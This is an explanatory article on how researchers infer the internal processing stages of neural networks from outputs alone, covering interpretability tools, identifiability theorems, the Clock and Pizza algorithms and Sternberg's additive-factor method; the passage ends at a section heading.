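# Inferring the internal processing stages of neural networks from behaviour alone

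## What a processing stage is and what can be measured from outside

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Engineers choose the layout of these operations, and training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers on which their results depend. For each input, the operations also produce intermediate results, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of them, but they can be hard to interpret.

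Most users of the strongest AI models have no such copy. The companies that build these models tend to offer them through an interface that accepts text or images and returns an answer, sometimes with a few figures. This is black-box access, in which users can record inputs and outputs but cannot see the weights and activations. They can try to infer the model's internal sequence of operations by varying the inputs and measuring the outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, call this kind of study behavioural interpretability. They also point out that deeper study requires access that is often unavailable once a model is in commercial use.

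### Stages, layers and components

A processing stage is an operation that takes the result of earlier operations and passes its own result on. If a network first located the red objects in a photograph, then counted them, then turned the count into a word, it would have three stages. Stages are defined by what gets done and in what order, regardless of where in the network it happens, so a stage is not the same as a layer or a component.

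A layer is a unit of construction. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers built to the same plan. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the input, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic of layer n is

h(n) = h(n − 1) + A(n) + M(n),

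where h(n − 1) is the set of activations that arrives from the layer below, and A(n) and M(n) are what the attention module and the MLP add to it. Every layer thus writes into a running total. Nothing in this arithmetic obliges one layer to finish a job before the next begins, and a single functional step can stretch over many layers.

There is some evidence that a single step can span several layers. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a name may arrive in pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examines the hypothesis that the early layers jointly assemble such pieces into whole entities, such as the name "Beats Music". *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages for language models in general, each covering a band of layers, based on experiments that deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring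 ones. In the first stage, the model assembles word pieces. In the second, it builds up features of each token from its context but makes little progress towards predicting the next word. Candidate predictions gain strength in the third, and in the fourth the model removes features that only add noise to the prediction. This scheme is a hypothesis, but if a network still works after two neighbouring layers are swapped, those layers can hardly be two steps in a strict order.

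A component is a part that engineers designed as a unit and often trained separately, such as the image encoder described below. It may contain dozens of layers and carry out several functional steps.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) clear up similar confusions with neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, using a cash register as an example. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from the right and carry when a sum exceeds nine, or it might use binary numbers. The implementation level consists of the gears or silicon circuits that do this. Processing stages belong to the algorithmic level, while layers and components belong to the implementation level. In a behavioural experiment, researchers observe the computational level directly and try to infer the algorithmic level.

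Calling two steps separate also requires a criterion. The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, treats two steps as separate only if each can be changed without changing the other.

### One image question, from pixels to answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Suppose a user uploads a photograph, 3,000 pixels wide, of a kitchen table with three red cups and two blue ones, and asks how many red cups there are. Designs differ, but a common one works like this:

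1. Ordinary software shrinks the photograph to a size that the image encoder accepts. At a width of 336 pixels, a cup that measured 90 pixels across in the original measures about ten. No later operation can recover detail that disappears here. (Some models cut large photographs into tiles instead, which preserves more.)
2. The software divides the picture into small squares called patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, a square picture of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 × 24 = 576 of them. Each patch becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers, together with information about its position. A cup ten pixels across may fit inside one patch or straddle as many as four.
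3. The image encoder, usually a transformer itself, exchanges information between the patches over many layers. It still puts out vectors tied to places in the picture, but each now reflects the surroundings of its patch as well.
4. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the format of the language model.
5. The language model receives the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence, passes the sequence through its layers and puts out a score for every token in its vocabulary. If "three" has the highest score, "three" is normally the answer.

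*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes a language model's prefill phase, in which it processes the whole input in parallel, from its decoding phase, in which it writes the response one token at a time. The model makes one forward pass, or run from input to output, for each token it writes. A one-word answer therefore takes roughly one pass through a fixed number of layers, whether the photograph shows three cups or thirty.

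The list gives the order of the components but not the order of the functional steps, because the designers never specified those. The encoder's vectors might already contain the count, or the language model might do the counting from vectors that only register red things in various places. The same wrong answer, "two", could occur because the shrinking blurred two cups into one, because the encoder failed to separate them, or because the language model received enough information but produced a number that is common in captions instead.

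### What an interface returns

A behavioural measurement is anything recorded from a model's outputs. The least informative is a single one-word answer. Many such answers together give an accuracy, and the errors are informative too. If a model is asked how many red cups are in a photograph of three red cups and two blue ones, "five" would suggest that it counted every cup regardless of colour. "Two" is less helpful, because the model could have missed a red cup or mixed up red with blue. A photograph with four red cups and two blue ones would separate these explanations, since a missed cup would give "three" and a colour mix-up would still give "two". Much of the skill in behavioural work is choosing inputs for which rival explanations predict different mistakes.

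Repeating a question also measures how firm a response is. Many interfaces draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If "three" is the answer in 70 of 100 runs, its estimated probability is 0.70, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many runs. If an interface always returns the most likely token, repetition adds almost no information. The experimenter then has to vary the photograph or the wording slightly, which measures sensitivity to the input rather than the spread of the model's probabilities.

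Logits make most of this repetition unnecessary. They are the scores that the network gives to each possible output, and the model converts them into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A single forward pass thus provides the probabilities that repeated sampling only estimates. The great advantage is that they move before the answer does. If a little noise in the photograph lowers the probability of "three" from 0.95 to 0.60, the one-word answer stays the same and only the probabilities show that the noise had an effect. Interfaces that provide such figures mostly return the logarithms of the probabilities for a few top tokens, but this is enough for many purposes: the denominator is the same for every token, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between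 the two logits. One practical nuisance is that "three", "Three" and "3" are different tokens, and their probabilities have to be added up.

Many recent models write reasoning tokens before they answer, and each token requires a forward pass. The token count therefore gives a rough idea of how much computation preceded the answer, which the answer and its logits don't show. It is the nearest thing to a reaction time that an ordinary interface offers. Some providers hide the reasoning text but still report its length because they charge for it. The measure is crude, since a model may write at length by default and not because a question is hard.

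In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) urge researchers to characterise behaviour as richly as possible when comparing networks with people, and regard reaction times as underused. The advice also applies to black-box work, because quite different mechanisms can give the same answers, and each further kind of measurement may distinguish some of them.

### Three tools for looking inside

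Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by examining and altering its internal computations. It requires access to the weights, so researchers practise it mainly on open models and inside the companies that own closed ones. On an open model, researchers can use it to check whether the internals support a conclusion drawn from the outputs. Three of its tools are most useful for this.

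A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. One could collect the encoder's output for thousands of photographs, label each with its number of red cups, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the number. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the information is present at that point in the network, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may not use it. A probe can also succeed by memorising. To guard against this, they recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and reporting how much better the real one does.

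The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into output scores. It applies the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses after its last layer, to show what the model would answer if processing stopped at the middle layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one, which is often untrue. Like the probe, it does not establish causation.

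Activation patching tests causes. (The name is unrelated to image patches.) The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as a photograph with three red cups and a matching one with two, and copies activations at a chosen place from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts from "two" towards "three", those activations carry information that the model uses. To measure the shift, the researcher can score each run by the logit of "three" minus the logit of "two", and express the change in score as a fraction of the difference between the two original runs. Suppose the score is +4 for the first photograph, −4 for the second, and +2 for the second after the copying. The intervention has then recovered (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%, of the difference. A null result is harder to interpret, because a second pathway through the network may carry the same information.

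These tools give an incomplete view. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuits researchers extract from models (sets of connected parts that produce a given behaviour) typically explain 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. So when a behavioural inference disagrees with an internal analysis, the behavioural inference is not necessarily wrong.

### From Donders to artificial cognition

Inferring hidden steps from behaviour is a much older idea than neural networks. In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders set out to time mental operations that nobody could observe. Until then, many scientists had assumed that such operations took no time, according to the Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders*. Donders compared three tasks. In the simplest, a person presses a button when a light comes on. In the second, there are two lights and the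 person responds to only one, which requires telling them apart. In the third, each light has its own button, so the person must also choose a response. If the three tasks take 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds, subtraction gives 40 milliseconds for telling the lights apart and 50 for choosing the response. This calculation assumes that adding a step does not change how long the others take. Sternberg's later method, which checks whether effects add, does not need that assumption.

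In 2017 Barrett and Ritter's team at the AI company DeepMind applied the approach to deep networks. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology* (Barrett and Ritter, 2017) describes their experiment, which they borrowed from research on how children learn words. They showed image-classifying networks a test object along with two others, one matching it only in shape and the other only in colour, and counted how often the network gave the test object the label of its shape-match. The networks strongly favoured shape, as children do. Perhaps more important for later work, the strength of this preference varied between networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Networks with very different preferences performed the task equally well, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. A behavioural finding about one trained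 network therefore may not hold for another of the same design.

Three years later, Taylor and Taylor (2020) made the general case for such experiments in *Artificial cognition*. They argued that psychologists had produced robust models of perception, attention and memory without observing these processes directly, and that networks pose the same problem, because often only the input and output are available, and even with full access nobody could read an explanation off millions of parameters. Progress in mechanistic interpretability has somewhat weakened the argument about parameters, but the argument about limited access is as strong as it was. They proposed documenting how a behaviour varies, testing explanations for it with controlled inputs that could prove them wrong, and then finding the conditions under which the behaviour stops. The last step is to change the machine and see whether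 the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts, though this is rarely possible with black-box access.

One of their examples shows that an experiment can only rule out the alternatives that its inputs contain. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", whereas the networks tended towards "elephant". This is compatible with the earlier DeepMind result, because that experiment tested shape against colour and a network that prefers shape to colour may still prefer texture to shape.

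Taylor and Taylor and the DeepMind team both wanted to explain how networks work. Ma and Peters use much the same experiments for the opposite purpose. They want networks that can serve as models of human behaviour, so they would revise a network that errs where people do not. For someone trying to find out how the network works, the same error is evidence about its stages and may be more useful than a correct answer.

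## When identical behaviour hides different mechanisms

Consider two small networks that each receive three numbers, x1, x2 and u. One adds x1 and x2 and multiplies the sum by u. The other multiplies x1 and x2 by u separately and then adds the two products. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, they calculate

(2 + 3) × 4 = 5 × 4 = 20

2 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 8 + 12 = 20.

The two networks give the same output for every possible input, because (x1 + x2)u = x1u + x2u for all numbers. But their stages come in opposite order, and an experimenter could not tell from any number of correct answers which network produced them. A mechanism is identifiable only if the available measurements could, in principle, single it out among the candidates, so the order of the stages is not identifiable from these answers.

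### What errors add

The two networks behave differently if their intermediate results are noisy. Suppose that each result of the first stage has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the sum-first network, multiplying by 4 increases the standard deviation to 4. In the product-first network, adding the two products gives a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. Both networks still answer 20 on average, but the sum-first network's answers vary almost three times as widely.

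An experimenter will seldom know how large the internal noise is, so measuring the scatter at several values of u is more useful than measuring it at one. If u rises from 4 to 8, the scatter of the sum-first network doubles, while that of the product-first network stays at 1.4. This works only if the noise arises between the stages. Noise in the inputs passes through the same overall function in both networks, so it has the same effect on both outputs. Noise added to the final output doesn't distinguish the networks either. The random choice of tokens in a language model is noise of this last kind, because it happens after the network has computed its logits.

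Trained networks usually have no random noise inside a forward pass. Their internal errors tend to be systematic, for instance when a network has learned an operation well for some values and badly for others. These errors can serve the same purpose. If both networks could multiply correctly only up to a product of 15, the sum-first network would fail on 5 × 4, whereas the product-first network would compute 8 and 12 correctly and answer 20.

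### The factoring test

One behavioural test can rule out certain mechanisms without any errors at all. Suppose that a stage compresses part of the input, x, to a summary g(x), and that x affects the output only through this summary. The whole network then has the form

f(x, u) = h(g(x), u),

where u is the rest of the input (the context) and h is the later processing. If two inputs have the same summary, so that g(x) = g(x′), then f(x, u) = f(x′, u) for every u. The two inputs must be interchangeable in every context.

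In the sum-first network the summary is x1 + x2, so the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 4) must be interchangeable. Both give 20 when u is 4 and 35 when u is 7. A network that computes x1u + x2u² also gives 5 for both pairs when u is 1, so it seems to pass. But when u is 4, the pair (2, 3) gives 8 + 48 = 56 and the pair (1, 4) gives 4 + 64 = 68. This difference rules out a bottleneck that keeps only the sum. Testing only at u = 1 would have missed it, so a test in a single context is not enough.

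The product-first network passes the test in every context even though it never computes x1 + x2, so passing shows only that such a bottleneck is possible.

Transformer layers add their outputs to a running total, so information about x can bypass the stage that summarises it. A transformer might well compute the sum, use it, and still fail the test because x1 also reaches the output by another route. Failure therefore rules out a bottleneck that nothing bypasses, but not a stage that computes the summary.

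*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applies the same logic to models that produce sequences. For a piece moving on a grid, "up, right" and "right, up" lead to the same square, so a model that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after both. The paper compares models with a deterministic finite automaton, a machine in which the current state alone determines what may follow. Its compression metric measures whether a model treats pairs of sequences that lead to the same state alike, and its distinction metric measures whether the model correctly separates pairs that lead to different states. Both are necessary because a model that treated all sequences alike would score perfectly on compression. Language models give every continuation at least a tiny probability, so the researcher's decision about what counts as allowed is somewhat arbitrary.

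### How much evidence an experiment can give

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish, and how much experimentation that takes. In each trial, the experimenter sets some of the network's units, lets the network run and records other units. Every candidate mechanism assigns probabilities to the possible results. To establish a claim, such as that the network contains a feedback loop, the experimenter uses a rule whose probability of wrongly asserting the claim is at most α, whatever the true mechanism is.

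The central quantity is the information distance

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ w(a) KL(P(a, θ) ‖ P(a, θ′)) ].

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ ranges over all mechanisms for which the claim is false (strictly, the minimum is an infimum), and w(a) is the share of trials in which the experimenter takes action a. P(a, θ) is the distribution of results that θ produces under that action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results separate two mechanisms. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a result's probability under θ to its probability under θ′, averaged over the results that θ produces. D* is the evidence per trial against the closest alternative when the experimenter divides the trials among actions in the best way.

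He and colleagues proved that if D* is zero, no valid rule can assert the claim with a probability above α, however many trials there are. If D* is positive, a rule that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. They also found a testing procedure whose cost approaches this minimum as α becomes very small, even if the experimenter starts with no knowledge of the mechanism.

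For the sum-and-product networks, D* is zero when their answers are perfect. With the noise described above, a normal distribution and u fixed at 4, the scatter is 4 for the sum-first network and 1.4 for the product-first network. If the sum-first network is the true one, each trial provides 2.46 units of evidence. For α = 0.05 the numerator is log 20, or about 3.0, so the minimum is 1.2 trials on average. If the product-first network is the true one, each trial provides only 0.60 units, and the minimum rises to about five trials. The minimums differ because an answer such as 30 is almost impossible under the narrow scatter, while an answer such as 21 is unsurprising under either.

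### A loop and a chain with the same outputs

He and colleagues also constructed two networks that differ internally even though D* is exactly zero for one kind of behavioural experiment. The first is a recurrent network of four on-off units, each of which reads the other three. A unit should switch on when an odd number of the others are on, and it follows this rule with a probability between 0.78 and 0.85, depending on the unit. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it with a reliability of 0.697. In the experiment, the experimenter sets unit 1, lets the network update twice, and reads unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

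In both networks, the output equals the input in 57.8% of trials from each of the 16 possible starting states. A unit's reliability p can be converted into a fidelity, 2p − 1, which is 0 for a unit whose output is random and 1 for a perfect unit. In the recurrent network, the starting values of the other three units each enter the calculation twice and cancel, leaving the input weakened by the product of the four fidelities, 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155. In the chain, two copying steps weaken the input by 0.394 × 0.394, which is also 0.155. The output therefore matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2 = 0.578 in both networks.

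The claim concerned integrated information, which one theory identifies with consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and next states disappears when one cuts the system where the cut does the least damage. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Whether or not one accepts the theory, a feedback loop and a one-way chain gave the same results.

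Also recording one interior unit after the first update is enough to tell the mechanisms apart. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, or about four trials if the experimenter records all four units. However, recording only some of the units can be no more informative than recording none. When one of the four units went unrecorded, mechanisms produced identical one-step data even though their integrated information differed by as much as 1.13 bits, close to the maximum of 1.21 bits for a system of this size.

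The result about blindness covers only experiments that set the input and read the output at one fixed delay, here two updates. If the experimenter reads the output after one update (from unit 2 of the chain), the two networks' probabilities differ by up to 48 percentage points for some starting states. After three updates, with unit 4 as the chain's output, they differ by up to 7 points. He and colleagues proved that every recurrent network of this general type has a feed-forward twin for any chosen delay. But the twin matches at that delay, and their construction needs a fresh copy of all the units for every time step, so four units and two updates become twelve units. Behaviour at several delays can therefore contain information that behaviour at one delay does not.

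Someone who receives one-word answers from a language model is in much the same position as the experimenter with a single delay, since the answer always arrives after the last layer. Behavioural evidence about such a model may still be useful, but the theorem means we cannot assume so without specifying what we are measuring and which mechanisms we are trying to distinguish.

### Equal accuracy and different circuits

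The loop and the chain are artificial, but trained networks can also differ internally while behaving the same. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence of zeros and ones was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then used activation patching between sequences to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried this information in each network. At a required success rate of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

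They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small and five other language models of the same size, which differed from one another only in their random seed. The models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and all six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The parts studied here were attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention module. It took three heads to carry the answer in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

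Such counts depend on the threshold. In one of the five seed models, the best pair of heads succeeded 90.7% of the time, so raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would increase its count from two heads to three. The contrast with GPT-2 small is less sensitive to the threshold, because its best pair succeeded only 46.6% of the time. Results close to a threshold also take more interventions to confirm, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. The best set in GPT-2 small exceeded the 90% threshold by half a percentage point, and confirming this took a median of about 94,000 interventions, compared with 528 for a model whose best pair reached 96.3%.

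The formula is also useful for planning audits. Before auditing seven larger language models, He and colleagues registered claims about which heads suffice for a task, along with predictions of how much work each claim would take to establish. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and the amount of work fell within the predicted range for 89% of these. All of this required access to the models' internals.

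The trained networks are weaker evidence about the limits of behaviour than the loop and the chain, because they had equal or nearly equal accuracy, which is a much looser match than identical behaviour. Two networks that are always right may still differ in how strongly they prefer the right answer, and that difference may reflect their circuits.

### When the outputs determine the weights

At the other extreme, a network's outputs can determine nearly everything about it. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves this for a class of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive input and otherwise outputs zero. A network of ReLUs therefore computes a piecewise linear function, whose slope changes where a unit switches on or off. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(2x − 6) produces a kink at x = 3.

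With two or more inputs, the points where a unit switches form a line or surface called its boundary. The boundaries of first-layer units are straight. Those of later units bend, and Rolnick and Körding proved that they bend exactly where they cross the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. If two boundaries cross and only one bends there, the unit with the bent boundary comes later. This makes the order of the layers visible, unlike in the sum-and-product example, where addition and multiplication can change places without altering the result. A ReLU between two layers generally prevents this kind of rearrangement.

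Their main theorem is that the boundaries determine the architecture and all the weights and biases of the hidden layers, up to two symmetries. (A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs.) The assumptions are:

- The network is fully connected and consists of ReLUs.
- Whenever a unit switches on or off, the linear function that the network computes changes too.
- The boundaries of any two connected units intersect somewhere.
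- The network does not belong to an exceptional set of measure zero, which randomly drawn weights would avoid with probability one.

The two symmetries are reordering the units within a layer, and doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Neither changes the function or the order of operations. A further theorem extends the result to an experimenter who does not know the boundaries beforehand but can choose inputs freely and observe the outputs. In experiments on small networks, some of them trained to recognise handwritten digits, the method recovered weights very accurately. It fails when the outputs are noisy.

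The condition on intersecting boundaries excludes more than a few rare cases. If one unit is always off when another is on, a slight change in the weight between them does not affect the output, so nobody can infer that weight from behaviour. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a related condition for certain networks with two hidden layers: the weights are identifiable only if no unit in the second hidden layer has incoming weights and a bias that are all negative. Such a unit never switches on, because the ReLUs before it cannot produce negative values, so replacing its weights with other negative ones would not change the network's output.

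Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the positive result to every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide. Each has an open set of weights that the function determines up to the two symmetries. An open set that contains one choice of weights also contains all sufficiently similar choices, but it need not contain most choices. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed open sets of weights that remain ambiguous even though no unit is superfluous. Perhaps more important for the study of stages, they showed that if two networks with generic weights (weights without special coincidences) compute the same function, both must be consistent with the layer order that the bends reveal. Most architectures can even compute functions that no shallower generic network can, however wide it is. Theorems about the minimum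 number of sequential steps in language models express a similar idea.

### How many queries, and of what kind

An experimenter can make only finitely many queries. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved that for networks built from analytic functions (a type of smooth function), almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough to determine the function, where q is the number of parameters. For ReLU networks, no finite set of inputs is enough in general, because two networks can agree on every tested input and still differ by a narrow spike between those inputs, so only approximate guarantees are possible.

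Internal recordings greatly reduce the number of queries needed. A smooth network of ten layers, each with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, has 101,000 parameters, so the theorem calls for 202,001 queries if one sees only the outputs. If one can record every layer, 101 queries are enough for almost all choices of weights, under mild conditions on the activation function. Sarangi and colleagues also note that the internal recordings determine the weights themselves, whereas the output queries determine only the function.

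Similar results exist for attention. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that queries determine the parameters of a single attention head, as long as its output is not always zero. This is no longer true with several heads, because if two heads distribute their attention in exactly the same way, only the sum of their contributions reaches the output, and one could shift part of the contribution from one head to the other without changing that sum. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, showed that this is the only ambiguity in their setting. Once one merges heads with identical attention and discards those whose contributions cancel, the outputs on three-token sequences determine the rest. Behaviour can therefore reveal how many distinct, non-cancelling heads a model has, but not how many heads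 engineers built.

These theorems apply to a single layer that accepts any list of real numbers and returns exact numerical outputs. A commercial language model has dozens of layers, accepts text, and returns words or a few rounded probabilities. The theorems refute the general claim that behaviour can never reveal a mechanism, but they don't show how to infer the stages of such a model from its answers. Even people who have the model's weights can disagree about which explanation of its computation is right.

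### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

In a case between these extremes, two mechanisms are equally accurate but produce different patterns in the logits. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so three hours after 10 is 1. Their clock had 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks learned to place the numbers on circles, then computed the answer in one of two ways.

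In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers on a circle, which requires multiplication. In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different.

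For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the logits on one circle are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k determines how the numbers are arranged on the circle. For the correct answer, the shared term equals 1. The Clock logit is then always 1, while the Pizza logit depends on the difference between a and b. With k = 1, the sums 10 + 10 and 54 + 25 both have the answer 20. The Clock gives a logit of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives 1 for the first and only 0.03 for the second, because 54 and 25 are almost opposite each other. Real networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer on another.

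To quantify the pattern, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs explains nearly all of the variation. The network with the Pizza algorithm scored 0.17 and the one with the Clock algorithm 0.85. Calculating this measure requires only the network's outputs for the 3,481 pairs of 59 numbers. A modified version would also work with log-probabilities, because the extra factor in the Pizza formula multiplies all the logits and so also shrinks the gap between the correct answer and a wrong one.

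But the researchers inferred the Pizza algorithm from the networks' internal representations and gradients as well as their outputs. Once they had a formula for it, they could use the outputs to distinguish it from the Clock. A good fit alone would have been misleading, because when they reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, the Clock formula still explained about 75% of the variation in its logits. The Pizza formula explained 99%, and only this comparison showed that the Clock formula was wrong. Some networks used neither algorithm.

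Researchers also disagree somewhat about how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number by combining partial information about it. (If a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8.) On this view, groups of neurons each narrow down the answer, and the network combines their results. Both views can be correct because they describe the computation at different levels of detail. An experimenter must therefore decide how finely to divide the computation before testing whether two networks have the same stages.

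### What makes an inference possible

Inferring a mechanism from behaviour requires, above all, a restricted set of candidates. In the sum-and-product example, a scatter of 4 is evidence for the sum-first network only if the internal noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise can have any size, a product-first network with noise of 2.8 on each product produces the same scatter, and D* falls back to zero for an experiment with u fixed at 4. The experimenter then has to justify the assumption about the noise or vary u. The theorems on ReLU networks are likewise strong because they consider only a narrow class of networks. However, the true mechanism may not be among the candidates, and the best of them can still fit quite well.

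More detailed outputs make the remaining candidates easier to distinguish. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks produce different logits even when both give the same correct answer. However, Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that even yes-or-no answers can approximately determine the parameters of a single attention head, although this requires stronger assumptions.

If only one-word answers are available, the sums a network gets wrong could be important evidence of its algorithm. Zhong and colleagues point out that a Pizza network is more likely to fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on its circle, while the Clock formula predicts no such weakness. A network that gets every sum right provides no evidence of this kind until the experimenter finds inputs difficult enough to make it fail.

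## Testing for separate stages by checking whether effects add

In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), Sternberg proposed a way to find stages without a formula for what any of them computes. Suppose two changes to a task each slow people down. If making both changes at once slows people by the sum of the two delays, the changes are additive factors, and this is evidence that they act on different stages. The additive-factor method has become a standard tool of experimental psychology but has also attracted serious criticism.

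### The method step by step

The method tests a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that the stages run in series, so that stage A finishes before stage B begins and the reaction time is the sum of their durations. The second is selective influence, the assumption that a manipulation changes one stage and leaves the others as they were. If factor F changes only the duration of A, and factor G only that of B, then

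RT(F, G) = T_A(F) + T_B(G).

The experimenter tests every combination of the two factors. In a classic example, a person memorises a few digits, sees another digit and reports whether it was among them. The experimenter can blur the digit, which should slow its identification, and can lengthen the memorised list, which should slow the search through memory. Suppose that identification takes 150 milliseconds for a clear digit and 200 for a blurred one, that the search takes 100 milliseconds for two memorised digits and 180 for four, and that everything else takes 150. These invented durations give the following reaction times:

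| | Two memorised digits | Four memorised digits |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 ms | 480 ms |
| Blurred digit | 450 ms | 530 ms |

Blurring costs 50 milliseconds in both columns. The interaction contrast expresses this as one number:

RT(blurred, four) − RT(blurred, two) − RT(clear, four) + RT(clear, two) = 530 − 450 − 480 + 400 = 0.

Now suppose that people compare the blurred image with each memorised digit in turn, without cleaning it up first. If blur adds 25 milliseconds to every comparison, it adds 50 milliseconds in total with two digits and 100 with four. The last reaction time rises to 580 milliseconds and the contrast to 50, because both factors now affect the search. In the real experiment the effects were additive, according to *Additive Effects of Item-Specific and Congruency Sequence Effects in the Vocal Stroop Task*, and Sternberg concluded that blur and list length affect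 separate stages.

The method works with average reaction times, and the averages add even if the durations of the two stages are correlated. However, it doesn't reveal the order of the stages or how long each one takes. For example, the table would be the same if identification took 50 milliseconds less and the search took 50 milliseconds more in every condition.

Researchers can extend the method to more than two stages. *Timing the Brain* (2005) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene divided the task into identifying the number, comparing it with five, choosing a response and checking for errors. To vary the first three steps, he wrote the number as a digit or a word, chose numbers near five or far from it, and assigned the response to the dominant or the other hand. For the fourth, he compared correct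 trials with errors. The effects of all four variables were additive.

### What selective influence requires

Selective influence requires that F changes A but not B, and that G changes B but not A. Sternberg says experimenters should check all four conditions where possible, because if F has no effect on a measure of B, the measure may simply be insensitive. Only finding a second factor that does affect the measure can rule this out.

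One of his examples is an experiment by Seth Roberts in which rats pressed a lever for food. On some trials no food came, and the rats pressed fastest at about the time they had learned to expect it. Moving the usual feeding time from 20 to 40 seconds shifted this peak by 20 seconds but changed the peak rate of pressing by only 1.3 presses a minute (standard error 2.5). Making food more frequent raised the peak rate by 42 presses a minute and shifted the peak by only 1.1 seconds (standard error 1.0). The rats therefore seem to have a timing process and a response process that can change separately.

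Roberts had a separate measure for each process. A reaction time combines the contributions of all stages, so an experimenter who has only reaction times must also assume a rule for how those contributions combine, in this case addition. Additive effects support this rule and selective influence together. An interaction is harder to interpret, because either assumption could be wrong.

Selective influence allows the st
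ages' durations to be statistically dependent. In the definition used by Zhang, Yang and Kujala (2018) in *Testing Selective Influence Directly Using Trackball Movement Tasks*, the durations must have the same joint distribution as g_A(F, C) and g_B(G, C), where g_A and g_B are functions and C is a shared random influence that does not depend on F or G. If C is a person's alertness, for example, a drowsy moment may lengthen both stages.

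Each factor should also change how a stage runs without adding, removing or replacing a stage, because otherwise the four conditions no longer measure the same process. The data must be precise too. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 10 milliseconds and the errors are independent, the contrast has a standard error of 20. A measured contrast of zero is then compatible with a true interaction of nearly 40 milliseconds, not far below the 50 in the example. Sternberg warns against concluding that effects add just because a test for an interaction was not significant.

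### Additive effects without discrete stages

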